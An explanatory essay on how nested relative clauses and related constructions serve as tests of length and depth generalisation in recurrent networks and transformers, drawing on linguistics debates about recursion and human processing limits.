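# Relative clauses as tests of whether sequence models generalise to sentences longer than their training data

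## Relative clauses, recursion and sentences longer than the training data

A relative clause is a clause that modifies a noun, as *that the dog chased* does in *The cat that the dog chased meowed*. A noun inside a relative clause can take a relative clause of its own, and English grammar sets no limit on this nesting, so anyone who knows the rule can, in principle, form sentences of any length. Since the early 1990s, researchers have used this fact to test neural networks by training them on sentences up to some length and checking whether they perform as well on longer or more deeply nested ones. These networks are sequence models, programs that take in words in order and, in most of this work, predict the next one. The large language models behind today's chatbots are also sequence models.

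### Building a nested sentence

It helps to start from three words and add one clause at a time. The small numbers match each verb to its subject.

- The cat₁ meowed₁.
- The cat₁ that the dog₂ chased₂ meowed₁.
- The cat₁ that the dog₂ that the boy₃ saw₃ chased₂ meowed₁.

*The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed* means that the boy saw the dog, the dog chased the cat, and the cat meowed. The nouns come in the order 1, 2, 3 and their verbs in the order 3, 2, 1, so the first noun is farthest from its verb, with eight words between *cat* and *meowed*. This is called centre embedding, because each new clause is placed in the middle of another. Both relative clauses are object relatives, because the noun each one modifies is the object of the clause's verb (the dog chased *the cat*).

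Embedding depth is the number of clauses nested inside the main clause, so the three sentences have depths 0, 1 and 2. Each level adds four words, so a sentence of this pattern with depth *d* has 3 + 4*d* words, or 23 at depth 5. Most people lose track of the sentence long before depth 5, many of them at depth 2.

The same events also fit into a sentence that never breaks off:

- The boy₁ saw₁ the dog₂ that chased₂ the cat₃ that meowed₃.

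Here each new clause goes at the end, a structure called right branching. The main clause is now *The boy saw the dog*, and *meowed* has moved into a relative clause. The sentence has the same eleven words as its centre-embedded counterpart and also has depth 2, but at most one word separates a verb from its subject. That distance matters a good deal for memory, and neither length nor depth measures it.

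### The rule behind the sentences

Recursion means that a rule can apply to its own output. Linguists usually show this with rewrite rules, which replace the symbol on the left with the string on the right. Three rules are enough to generate both sentences above. S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase, RC for relative clause, N for noun and V for verb. Round brackets mark an optional part, and a vertical bar separates alternatives.

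- S → NP V (NP)
- NP → the N (RC)
- RC → that NP V | that V (NP)

The first rule gives a noun phrase followed by *meowed*. The second turns that noun phrase into *the cat* plus a relative clause, and the third turns the relative clause into *that*, a new noun phrase and *chased*. The rules are recursive because the second rule can apply again to the new noun phrase, producing *the dog* plus another relative clause. They set no limit on how many times this can happen. The other option in the third rule, *that* followed directly by a verb, produces the right-branching version.

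The rules also generate ungrammatical sentences such as *The cat that the dog meowed chased*, so a usable grammar has to specify which verbs take an object. *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (Elman, 1991) reports one of the earliest experiments on the subject. Its grammar has nearly the same form, with *who* in place of *that*. Elman sorted the verbs into those that require an object, those that allow one and those that cannot take one, and he made verbs agree with their subjects in number. The grammar permits sentences such as *Boys who girls who dogs chase see hear*, which means that dogs chase girls, the girls see boys, and the boys hear.

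A training set is finite, so it has a longest sentence and a most deeply nested one. Elman's last training corpus contained 10,000 sentences, which averaged about six words and had at most sixteen. The same grammar rules can generate sentences of any length, but only an experiment can show whether a network generalises beyond sixteen words.

### Fillers, gaps and unbounded dependencies

In *the cat that the dog chased*, the object of *chased* is *the cat*, which appears at the front instead of after the verb. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) gives the simpler example *The bagel, I liked*, where *the bagel* is the object of *liked*. The displaced phrase is called the filler, and the empty position where it is interpreted is called the gap. Questions with *who* or *what* follow the same pattern as relative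 clauses.

A filler and its gap can be in different clauses. In *the fruit which John said that Mary ate*, the gap comes after *ate*, inside a complement clause (a clause that serves as the object of a verb such as *said*). Adding another complement clause moves the filler and gap further apart, as in *the fruit which John said that Sue believed that Mary ate*. This step can again be repeated without limit. A grammatical link between two positions that any number of clauses can separate is called an unbounded dependency.

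To test filler-gap dependencies, Wilcox, Levy and Futrell (2019), in *What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?*, started with *I know who you insulted at the party* and added up to four clauses (*the gardener reported*, *the butler said* and so on) between *who* and *you insulted*, increasing the embedding depth from 1 to as much as 5. Ordinary text rarely has such deep embedding. *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (2019) reports 13,907 filler-gap dependencies in its training data, of which 758 spanned two layers of embedded clauses, 19 spanned three, and none spanned more. A model trained on this data has to generalise to handle four layers.

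### How the two kinds of network read a sentence

A recurrent neural network takes in one word at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state, a list of numbers whose size never changes. At each word it computes a new state from the old state and the word:

*h*ₜ = *g*(*U h*ₜ₋₁ + *W x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the list of numbers that represents the current word, *h*ₜ₋₁ is the previous state, *U* and *W* are tables of weights that the network learns in training, and *g* is a function that typically keeps the results within a fixed range. The network uses the same weights at every word, so it can run on a sentence of any length, but its state stays the same size. Elman's network had 70 hidden units, so 70 numbers had to represent everything important about the sentence so far, whether that was three words or sixteen.

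The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with *The flights the airline was canceling were full*. To give *were* a high probability, the network must retain the information that *flights* is plural while it processes the singular *airline* and *was*. In practice, the states of simple recurrent networks mostly hold information about recent words. This is partly because training multiplies the error signal at every step as it passes back through the sentence, and the signal often shrinks to almost nothing before it reaches a distant word.

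The LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network that eases this problem. It adds a second list of numbers, the context, and gates that multiply each number by a value between 0 and 1. The forget gate keeps a number if this value is near 1 and erases it if the value is near 0. Other gates control what enters the context and what passes from it to the hidden state. A number that encodes "plural subject, verb still to come" can therefore survive many words, but the context, like the hidden state, has a fixed size.

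The transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) call the standard architecture for large language models, has no such single summary. It keeps a separate list of numbers for every word. At word *i* it computes a weighted sum over that word and all earlier ones, an operation known as attention:

*a*ᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ, for all *j* up to *i*

The list *v*ⱼ carries the content of word *j*. The weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1, and each depends on how well words *i* and *j* match according to criteria the model has learned. Most of the weight can therefore fall on *flights* just before *were*, however many words lie in between. A transformer stacks many layers of this operation.

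Attention in a transformer combines information from different words in a weighted sum, which doesn't depend on their order, so designers usually add a positional encoding, a signal that marks each word's place in the sequence. If no training sentence is longer than sixteen words, the model has not been trained on position seventeen, which can cause errors on longer sentences regardless of what it has learned about clauses.

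### Next-word training and two ways of scoring

Both kinds of network commonly learn by predicting the next word. After *The cat that the dog*, the network gives every word in its vocabulary a probability. If the next word is *chased* and the network gave it a probability of 0.2, the loss (the size of the error) is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Training adjusts the weights to raise that probability; at 0.5, the loss would be 0.69. Nobody labels the clauses or subjects, so the network learns grammar only to the extent that it helps predict the next word.

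Perplexity turns these probabilities into a score for a whole text. It is the inverse of their geometric mean, and lower is better. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8 to the three words of *The cat meowed*, and 1/2 to the end-of-sentence mark. The product is 1/256, its fourth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. A model choosing among four equally likely options at each step would get the same score.

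Because perplexity is an average, it can hide an error on the one word that matters. If the probability of *meowed* falls to a sixteenth, the perplexity of this short sentence doubles. The same drop for this verb in the eleven-word nested sentence raises perplexity by only 26 per cent.

A minimal pair consists of a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence that differ in one respect, and the tester checks which one the model assigns a higher probability. For example, a model would narrowly pass if, after *The flights the airline was canceling*, it gave *were* a probability of 0.03 and *was* 0.02. Random guessing would pass half the time, so researchers report accuracy over hundreds of pairs and compare it with 50 per cent.

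This method can test more than agreement. Boguraev and colleagues change an earlier word and look at its effect on a later one. For example, *The boy who the man liked* can continue with *was*, because *who* marks a gap where the object of *liked* would be, whereas *The boy and the man liked* needs an object such as *him*. El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025), in *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, replace a transitive verb with an intransitive one, such as *escorts* with *evolves*, and compare the probabilities of the two whole sentences. Both versions need to have the same number of words, and do, because each additional word multiplies the sentence's probability by another number below one, which would put a longer sentence at a disadvantage.

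The drawback of this precision is that a minimal pair tests nothing outside the pair. A model that gave a probability of 0.9 to *airline* where *were* belongs could still pass.

### Tests inside and outside the training distribution

In machine learning, researchers usually test a model in-distribution, meaning on held-out sentences from the same source as the training data. Elman's main test was of this kind. He generated new sentences in the same way as his last training corpus and compared the network's predictions with the actual frequencies of the possible next words. The mean cosine between the two was 0.852, where 1 is a perfect match. This is decent evidence that the network had not simply memorised its sentences, but it doesn't show how the network would perform on sentences of thirty words.

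An out-of-distribution test uses inputs that differ from the training data in a known way. For example, the training sentences might have at most nine words and at most one relative clause, which always comes at the end of the sentence.

| Test | Example | Words | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | The girl fed the horse that kicked the boy | 9 | 1 |
| Longer | The girl fed the tired old grey horse that kicked the boy | 12 | 1 |
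| Deeper | Ann saw dogs that chased cats that meowed | 8 | 2 |
| New structure | The dog that the boy saw chased the cat | 9 | 1 |

Length generalisation is correct performance on sentences longer than any in training, and depth generalisation is the same for sentences with deeper nesting than any in training.

Published tests rarely separate length from depth as clearly as the table does. El-Naggar and colleagues trained networks on invented languages with sentences of three to eight words, then tested them on sentences of nine to ten and eleven to twenty. They made the longest sentences by joining shorter patterns, either end to end or with a conjunction, which added length without requiring deeper nesting. A separate test set put one object relative clause inside another. In their English-like language, each subject has an extra marker word, and the shortest sentence with this nesting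 has eleven words. The eight-word limit therefore excluded such nesting from training, so a network's failure on this set could be due to the new length, the new depth or both. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) separates the two by lengthening its test sequences both with and without further recursion.

None of these labels can be applied without checking the training data. Wilcox and colleagues tested their sentences on two LSTMs that other researchers had trained. When the gap was a direct object, the model with the larger training set, the One Billion Word Benchmark, linked *who* to its gap as strongly across four added clauses as across none. In the other model, trained on 90 million words of Wikipedia, the link weakened once three or four clauses intervened. The first result is depth generalisation if the billion words contain no dependency that long, but if they contain many, the model has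 passed an in-distribution test.

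## What passing or failing the test would show

If a tester has checked the training data and a network still fails on sentences nested more deeply than any it was trained on, the tester can conclude that the network lacks the rule for relative clauses only by relying on an argument about human speakers. Linguists developed that argument decades before anyone trained a network on such sentences.

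### The argument from productivity

1. People can understand an unlimited number of sentences, although each of them has heard only a finite number.
2. The best explanation is that people have learned recursive rules.
3. A learner with a recursive rule can apply it again, so it should cope with sentences longer and deeper than those it learned from.
4. A learner that fails on such sentences therefore probably lacks the rule.

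Wilhelm von Humboldt wrote in 1836 that language makes "infinite employment of finite means", as Sauerland and Trotzke (2011) recount in *Biolinguistic Perspectives on Recursion*. Noam Chomsky gave this idea a mathematical form in *Syntactic Structures* (1957). Pairs of words such as *if* and *then* can enclose a whole sentence, which can contain another such pair, and so on. Chomsky argued that no finite-state device can generate such a language. A finite-state device has a fixed number of states, and its only memory is which state it is in.

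A device with a finite number of states cannot track verb agreement at every depth of centre-embedding. A centre-embedded sentence of depth *d*, in the pattern of *The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed*, opens with *d* + 1 nouns. Each noun can be singular or plural, which gives 2ᵈ⁺¹ combinations, and in the present tense each combination requires a different series of verb forms. The device must be in a different state after each combination, so it needs at least 8 states at depth 2 and about two million at depth 20.

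By the same arithmetic, if nesting stopped at depth 2, the device would need only eight states to keep track of the nouns, so nobody would have to suppose a recursive rule. Levinson (2013), in *Recursion in Pragmatics*, points out that Chomsky's argument depends on assuming nesting of unlimited depth, because a finite-state device can produce any finite number of the patterns. He considers this assumption implausible for a brain.

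In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used the argument against neural networks. They wrote that a thinking system has to determine both which concepts it has in mind and how they fit together. *The dog chased the cat* and *The cat chased the dog* involve the same concepts, so a list of active concepts would be identical for both. Rules that operate on structured symbols can distinguish the two, and the same rules can build a longer thought out of a shorter one. Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that networks could do this without simply implementing such rules. Elman cites their doubt as one of the concerns his 1991 experiment bears on.

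### How people handle nested sentences

People can keep adding clauses to the end of a sentence more or less indefinitely. Hardt (2025), in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, gives the pattern *John believes Tom said everyone knows*. But this is weak support for the argument, because a finite-state device can produce the same pattern by looping. Centre embedding requires a stronger device, but people can handle very little of it. Hardt cites a 1995 rating study in which people found sentences of depth 1 easy and sentences with one more clause nearly incomprehensible.

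People's performance seems to decline gradually as nesting deepens. Larkin and Burns gave people a memory task in which they had to pair items the way a reader pairs nouns with verbs in a nested sentence. Performance fell at a steady rate with each added level and was imperfect even at depth 1. People mostly remembered the items but forgot their order. A reader who made the same mistake would remember the cat, the dog and the boy but not who chased whom.

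*The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired admitted met Jack* is a grammatical sentence of depth 2: the clinic hired the nurse, the nurse admitted the patient, and the patient met Jack. Without *admitted*, it has three subjects and only two verbs. In a questionnaire study by Edward Gibson and James Thomas (1999), readers rated incomplete sentences of this kind no worse than complete ones, as Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues (2010) report. The participants had worked through seven practice examples and could look back at the sentence. Hardt describes a later version in which readers could not re-read the sentences and rated the incomplete ones as better. Researchers call this effect the missing-verb illusion.

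People also have very little practice with deep centre embedding. In *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses*, Karlsson (2007) analysed 119 genuine examples of depth 2 or more from seven European languages. The deepest had depth 3, and all of those came from writing. Levinson reports that there were only thirteen of them, mostly from historical texts, and that Karlsson found only three spoken examples of depth 2. None of the 119 had one object relative clause inside another, which is the structure of the cat, dog and boy sentence and of many test sentences in this field. This structure is therefore very unfamiliar to most people.

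But rarity alone doesn't show that grammar has a depth limit. If one noun phrase in a hundred carried an interrupting relative clause, and speakers made the choice afresh each time, then one in ten thousand would have depth 2 and one in a million depth 3. Legate, Pesetsky and Yang (2013), in *Recursive Misrepresentations*, make this objection to Levinson and Karlsson, who don't estimate how rare deep embedding would be without a limit. They cite Markus Bader, who searched 92 million German sentences and found 423 with one centre-embedded relative clause inside another, about 4.6 per million. German writers can also move a relative clause to the end, and Bader compared how often they did so at each level. He found about as many double embeddings as he would expect if writers decided whether to move the clause independently at each level.

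Right-branching sentences also become rarer with depth. *Multiple final embedding of clauses* (2010) reports from English, Finnish, German and Swedish corpora that each further level is about seven times rarer than the one before, down to the fourth or fifth. Speakers would produce a constant ratio like this if they applied a recursive rule with a fixed probability. I would therefore not infer a grammatical limit from the corpus counts, and the case against unlimited human ability has to rest on the comprehension experiments.

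### Competence and performance

Chomsky answers those experiments by separating competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge with limited memory and wandering attention. In 1963 he and George Miller wrote that *The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt* "is surely confusing and improbable but it is perfectly grammatical". Hardt compares performance limits to friction, which makes Newton's laws hard to see in the motion of ordinary objects. Similarly, someone who knows how to multiply may fail to multiply two eight-digit numbers in their head but can usually do it with pencil and paper.

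Elman offers a pair of sentences that seems to support this. *The planet the astronomer the university hired saw exploded* is easier than *The cat the dog the mouse saw chased ran away*, although both have depth 2 and the same structure. If readers had no rule for depth 2, the choice of nouns shouldn't matter. But a reader could understand the first sentence with hardly any grammar, since universities hire astronomers, astronomers see planets, and the reverse rarely happens, so a test of grammar needs nouns that could fill each other's roles.

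Levinson raises a more awkward objection to the view that memory limits explain the difficulty of nested sentences. In conversation, people answer a question with a question, which may prompt another, and then answer them all in reverse order. For example, a customer asks for beer, and the shopkeeper asks the customer's age before responding to the request. Levinson reports nesting of this kind to at least depth 6, so a memory explanation has to account for why memory would fail at depth 2 inside a sentence but not across a conversation. Legate and colleagues reply that people may just be keeping several conversations going. They also extend the beer example to depth 2 by having the customer ask about the legal drinking age. They find that the exchange is very hard to interpret when each speaker's final answer is just *No*, but clear when the answers are fuller. Their reply at least shows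 that the conversational examples differ in form from bare nested sentences, because each answer usually includes a reminder of its question.

The missing-verb illusion raises a different problem. Gibson and Thomas attributed it to memory overload, which makes the reader forget that one of the verbs is still to come. But German readers don't show the illusion, and there is no reason to think they have better memories. In *Processing grammatical and ungrammatical center embeddings in English and German*, Engelmann and Vasishth built a simple recurrent network, the type Elman used, that showed the illusion in English but not in German, as human readers do. They attribute the difference to experience with each language's structures. German puts the verb at the end of a relative clause, so its readers are used to waiting for verbs. If that is right, people learn part of what looks like a fixed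 limit on performance, and knowledge is less separate from its use than the reply requires.

Christiansen and Chater would drop the distinction between an unbounded grammar and the memory limits on its use. In *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (1999), they trained networks on simple artificial languages with three kinds of recursion: right branching, centre embedding and crossed dependencies. In a crossed dependency, which Dutch allows, the nouns come first and their verbs follow in the same order. People find right branching easiest, crossed dependencies harder and deep centre embedding hardest, and the networks' performance followed the same order. The networks had no unbounded grammar with a separate memory limit, and Christiansen and Chater concluded that an account of human performance doesn't need one either. Christiansen (1994), in *Infinite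 Languages, Finite Minds*, had already argued that recurrent networks, which he treats as a kind of finite-state device, are probably powerful enough to model how people process and acquire language.

Christiansen and Chater's networks show that an unbounded grammar is unnecessary for explaining this ranking. They don't show that people lack such a grammar, because a recursive rule with a limited memory could produce the same ranking. If Christiansen and Chater are right, a network that breaks down at depth 3 matches human performance. But people may have the rule and break down anyway, and if Chomsky is right about this, a network's breakdown can't by itself show that the rule is missing. Either way, inferring a missing rule from a failure requires further evidence that memory was not the cause.

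### Elman's networks and the order of training

Elman's network suggests what a memory limit could look like inside a machine. He examined its hidden states with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of numbers varies most. He used two sentences that were not in the training data, *boy who boys chase chases boy* and *boys who boys chase chase boy*. Along one of these directions, the states for the two sentences stayed apart throughout the relative clause and came together at the main verb, so the network retained the number of the first noun until it was no longer needed.

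Elman also found that a relative clause followed much the same path through the network's hidden states as a main clause, but displaced to one side. A relative clause inside another relative clause displaced the path further, so the size of the displacement encoded the embedding depth. This encoding degraded after about three levels, which harmed predictions more in centre-embedded sentences than in right-branching ones, where the network could predict the next word without knowing the depth. Elman attributed the limit to the number of hidden units and the precision of their values.

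If a network's repeated pattern becomes less distinct with deeper embedding, it seems to me more likely that the network has learned a rule but has limited memory than that it has learned no rule. The evidence is thin, though. Elman gave no error rates by depth, and his main test was in-distribution, so he never measured how far the pattern would extend beyond the training data.

The network also learned only under special conditions. In pilot runs, Elman gave it the full range of complex sentences from the start and it failed to learn the task. He then divided the training into four phases, each with 10,000 sentences that the network went through five times. The first phase had no relative clauses. Sentences with relative clauses made up 25 per cent of the second, 50 per cent of the third and 75 per cent of the fourth. *Incremental Learning, or The Importance of Starting Small* also describes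 a second remedy, which kept the sentences the same but started the network with a limited memory that gradually improved. Elman thought this was the more realistic model of childhood, because children themselves change as they learn.

Douglas Rohde and David Plaut could not confirm that recurrent networks need simplified input at the start of training. In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language* (1997), they reported that the networks could learn similar artificial languages without it, and they developed the result in a longer paper two years later. The effect of training order is still an open question, which researchers took up again in 2026 with small language models.

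The dispute shows that a network's failure under one training procedure is poor evidence about what that type of network can learn. If Elman had stopped after his pilot runs, he would have reported that a simple recurrent network can't learn sentences with relative clauses. His later success showed that it can, and Rohde and Plaut's success without the staged input suggests that the earlier failure came from some detail of how he trained the network.

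### Why short sentences cannot settle the matter

If the deepest training sentence has depth 2, the training data are equally compatible with versions of our small grammar that stop at depth 2, stop at depth 3, or have no limit. The data therefore do not determine whether the rule is recursive or stops at depth 2, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Even a perfectly trained network faces this problem, and no amount of memory would remove it.

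E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that more data of the same kind doesn't help if the learner sees only grammatical sentences and they can come in any order. To learn L∞, a learner must at some point settle on "no limit" and stay with it. By then it has seen finitely many sentences, the deepest of which has, say, depth 7. The same sentences could have come from L₇, in which case the learner is wrong and no later sentence will correct it. A learner that always assumes the smallest limit that fits gets L₇ right but never arrives at L∞.

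Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, reply that Gold's proof doesn't apply if sentences occur with stable probabilities. A learner that hasn't encountered a structure after a long time can then infer that it is either ungrammatical or too rare to matter. In response, Marcus (1999) questions whether simple recurrent networks remove the need for learning devices specific to language.

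Rohde and Plaut's point helps to explain how children learn without correction, but it also creates a problem for a depth test. If a recursive rule adds another clause with probability one in seven, the ratio from the corpus study of right branching, it should produce a sentence of depth 3 or more once in every 343 sentences (7 × 7 × 7), or about 29 times in 10,000. A tester who removes those sentences gives the learner 10,000 sentences with none. Statistically, the learner should conclude that the language stops at depth 2, and it will then fail the test because it learned well from the data it had. This is less of a problem with natural text, because nobody has cut it off at a fixed depth.

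Simplicity could still favour the recursive rule, since one rule that can repeat is shorter than a separate rule for each level. In a 2010 study that Legate and colleagues summarise, Amy Perfors and colleagues weighed simplicity against fit to the data. They wrote three grammars for a small corpus of English speech to children, one with recursive rules, one with rules limited in depth and one with a mixture. The mixture was the most probable. So even for an ideal statistician, neither a pure recursive rule nor a pure depth limit is the obvious conclusion from everyday speech, and a test of depth generalisation largely measures which rule a learner favours when the data leave the question open. That is useful to know about a network, but it doesn't show that the network failed to learn what was in its training data.

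Success is also hard to interpret, because a network that handles depth 5 may have a rule that stops at depth 6, or may not be tracking clauses at all. Sauerland and Trotzke discuss a 2004 experiment in which Tecumseh Fitch and Marc Hauser presented people and cotton-top tamarins with strings of syllables from two classes, A and B. People mastered strings such as AABB, in which a run of As precedes the same number of Bs, but the tamarins did not. Fitch and Hauser took this as evidence of hierarchical processing, but the people could have counted the As and Bs. Later experimenters therefore required each A to match a particular B. A network could take the same shortcut with relative clauses. By counting nouns and verbs, it could detect that *admitted* was missing from the sentence about the patient, but it couldn't determine whether the clinic hired the nurse or the nurse hired the clinic.

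### An ideal grammar or human readers

A tester also has to decide what the network's answers should match, because the same behaviour can pass by one standard and fail by another.

| What the network does | Compared with the ideal grammar | Compared with English readers |
|---|---|---|
| Handles depth 4 as well as depth 1 | Success | Unlike people |
| Handles right branching but fails at depth 2 of centre embedding | Failure | Like people |
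| Prefers a depth-2 sentence with a verb missing | Failure | Like people |

Hardt judges models against the ideal grammar. He reasons that a language model may not share a human reader's memory limits, so it might show what competence looks like without them. This standard gives a definite right answer at every depth of embedding, which is why most tests of generalisation use it. But it does not distinguish a network that has the right rule and too little memory from one that has no rule. Only further work on the cause of the errors can do that.

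Human performance is the natural standard for Christiansen and Chater, whose networks are meant as models of people and would be worse models if they made no mistakes. It also suits anyone who wants to claim that networks fall short of human ability, but that claim requires actual human scores, which depend on who took part and how much help they had. German readers, for example, would give a different answer in the last row of the table. Practice also affects scores. Lampinen (2024), in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?*, found that people may score near chance when they first meet the hardest nested sentences, even after a training session. A tester who expects a network to get such sentences right at the first attempt is using the ideal grammar as the standard, and the network's failure would not show that people would have done better.

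## Choosing the construction and the memory it demands

Two sentences can have the same length and embedding depth but require very different amounts of memory. A tester therefore has to work out what a network must retain to get each kind of sentence right, and whether a method that uses less memory would produce the same answers.

### A stack for centre embedding

A centre-embedded sentence calls for a stack, a list in which the last item added (pushed) is the first one removed (popped). In the present tense and with plural cats, the earlier example becomes *The cats that the dog that the boy sees chases meow*. Processing it means pushing each noun onto the stack and, at each verb, popping the top noun, which is the verb's subject.

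| Word | Step | Stack afterwards (top at the right) |
|---|---|---|
| The | none | empty |
| cats | push *cats* | cats |
| that the | none | cats |
| dog | push *dog* | cats, dog |
| that the | none | cats, dog |
| boy | push *boy* | cats, dog, boy |
| sees | pop *boy* (singular) | cats, dog |
| chases | pop *dog* (singular) | cats |
| meow | pop *cats* (plural) | empty |

The stack also gives each verb's object. Popping *boy* at *sees* leaves *dog*, the object of *sees*, on top. Popping *dog* at *chases* then leaves *cats*, the object of *chases*. Popping *cats* at *meow* leaves the stack empty, and *meow* has no object.

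At its fullest the stack holds three nouns, one more than the embedding depth, so it has to grow with each level.

Testers often score only the verb forms in such sentences, a task known as nested subject-verb agreement. With three nouns, these scores can show whether a network has the order right only if the first and last nouns differ in number, as they do above (plural, singular, singular). If the nouns were singular, plural and singular, a network that matched the first verb to the first noun would produce the same verb forms as one that matched it to the last. Half of the eight possible patterns have this symmetry.

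A network can also get some agreement right without remembering every noun. Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, trained LSTMs on an invented language with nested agreement. The networks tended to do well on the innermost and outermost verbs and poorly on those in between. A network could produce this pattern by retaining only the first noun and the most recent one. At embedding depth 1 there are no other nouns, so this method would get every verb right. A test of nested agreement therefore has to reach at least depth 2 and score each verb separately.

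### Longer sentences that need no extra memory

In the right-branching version of the same length and depth, *The boy sees the dog that chases the cats that meow*, the same procedure pushes *boy* and pops it at *sees*, then does the same with *dog* at *chases* and *cats* at *meow*. The stack never holds more than one noun, however many clauses the sentence has. Three memory states are enough to track agreement: no stored subject, a singular one, or a plural one.

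A network could get every verb in this sentence right by making it agree with the nearest noun to its left, without representing clause structure. In the centre-embedded version, the same method would produce the wrong form, *meows*. Success on right-branching sentences is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a recursive rule, but these sentences make a good control. If a network fails on them too, the reason can't be a shortage of memory for nouns whose verbs haven't appeared yet.

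A relative clause that extends into a complement clause can be lengthened without increasing the memory load. In *The fruit which John said that Sue believed that Mary ate was ripe*, a reader has to remember that *fruit* is singular and still needs a verb, and that its gap is still to come. *John*, *Sue* and *Mary* are each followed immediately by their verbs. Adding complement clauses moves *fruit* further from its gap and from *was*, but no more than two nouns are ever waiting for a verb at the same time. People can follow quite long sentences of this kind, so they allow a fairer comparison between networks and people than deep centre embedding does.

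The shortcut in this case is to stop requiring objects after *which*. A network that did this would correctly accept the missing object after *ate*, but it would also accept the ungrammatical *The fruit which Mary ate pleased*. *The fruit* fills the gap after *ate*, so *pleased* still needs an object of its own. A test should include sentences like this one, with one gap too many.

### Counters and brackets

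Strings of brackets are the simplest model of nesting. Each noun can be written as an opening bracket and its verb as the matching closing bracket, with round brackets for singular nouns and curly ones for plural. The centre-embedded sentence about the cats then becomes { ( ) } and the right-branching one becomes { }. A Dyck language is the set of all correctly nested strings with a given number of bracket types.

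Checking strings with one type of bracket requires only a counter, which goes up by one for each opening bracket and down by one for each closing bracket. The string is correct if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. A counter also handles aⁿbⁿ, the language of *n* copies of *a* followed by *n* copies of *b*, as long as there is also a check that no *a* follows a *b*. For aⁿbⁿ the count rises and then falls, whereas for brackets it can change direction any number of times. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) call the bracket case dynamic counting in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*.

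With two bracket types, counting fails. After ( { the next closing bracket has to be curly, and after { ( it has to be round, but a counter for each type would read one in both cases. After ten opening brackets, the two counters can show only eleven different combinations (ten and zero, nine and one, and so on), but the brackets could have come in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different orders, each of which needs a different series of closing brackets. More counters wouldn't help for long. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) gives a bound on the number of memory configurations of a counter machine that is polynomial in the length of the string, while two or more bracket types require exponentially many.

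The same applies to relative clauses. If every noun in a test is singular, the sentences correspond to a single bracket type, and a network can pass by counting. To require a stack, a test has to mix singular and plural nouns or include questions about who did what to whom.

If nesting depth has a fixed limit, neither bracket matching nor verb agreement formally requires a stack, because a finite-state device can have one state for each possible list of open brackets. A network could in principle handle bounded nesting the same way, treating every list as a separate case, but then what it learned about shallow lists would not help it with deeper ones.

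Researchers like brackets because they allow exact proofs and offer no word meanings to guess from. Another reason is a theorem from around 1960 by Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger. It shows that every context-free language, or any language that rewrite rules like those for relative clauses can generate, comes from a bracket language by filtering the strings with a finite-state device and renaming the symbols. However, in their study of word orders, El-Naggar and colleagues object that bracket languages have tiny vocabularies, unrealistic amounts of self-embedding and few constructions, and they use object relative clauses as their example of an unbounded dependency instead. Their objection seems right for conclusions about English, since a network can fail on 50 nested brackets and still handle every sentence anyone has written.

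### Crossed dependencies and the choice between constructions

The crossed (or cross-serial) dependencies of Dutch require a queue, in which the first item added is the first one removed, because the first verb belongs to the first noun. A stack would return the last noun first.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested both orders using strings without any grammar. One task was to read a string of *a*s and *b*s and output it backwards, which is the order of nested verbs. Another was to output the string twice in its original order, which resembles crossed dependencies. They trained networks on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. Besides the usual networks, they tried recurrent networks with an added stack or tape, a tape being a memory the network can move along in both directions. The table gives the percentage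 of correct output symbols for the best run. Guessing would score 50.

| Network | Reversed string | Repeated string |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 62.0 | 50.3 |
| LSTM | 60.9 | 57.6 |
| Transformer | 62.3 | 52.8 |
| Recurrent network with a stack | 100.0 | 52.8 |
| Recurrent network with a tape | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The stack made the first task easy but barely helped with the second. Crossed dependencies are therefore good for finding out what kind of memory a network uses, but they are a poor choice for a test in English because English hardly has them.

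| Construction | What memory must hold | Shortcut that imitates success | Main reason to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-embedded object relatives | Every open noun, in order | Counting nouns and verbs, or guessing from meaning | Needs more memory at each depth, in real English |
| Nested subject-verb agreement | The number of every open noun, in order | Using only the first and latest nouns | Each verb has a clear right answer |
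| Right-branching relatives | One noun | Agreeing with the nearest noun | Control with the same length and depth |
| Relative clause reaching into complement clauses | The filler, and whether its gap has come | Dropping objects everywhere after *which* | Distance grows but memory does not |
| Cross-serial dependencies | Every open noun, first one first | Counting nouns and verbs | Tells a stack from a queue |
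| Brackets of several types | Every open bracket, in order | Counting, if the score ignores bracket types | Exact proofs |

The best test of the recursive rule in English probably uses centre-embedded object relatives whose nouns differ in number and could fill each other's roles, with right-branching sentences as the control. If a model failed only on the centre-embedded sentences, that would at least suggest that the difficulty comes from the nouns still waiting for their verbs.

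### What recurrent networks can represent

Whether a network can hold a stack depends on how precisely it can store numbers. With unlimited precision, it could keep a whole stack in the digits of one number. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes one such scheme, which pushes a 0 by replacing the stored number *g* with *g*/4 + 1/4. A 32-bit number can store only about 15 pushes this way. The paper therefore examines what networks can do with finite precision and one update per symbol.

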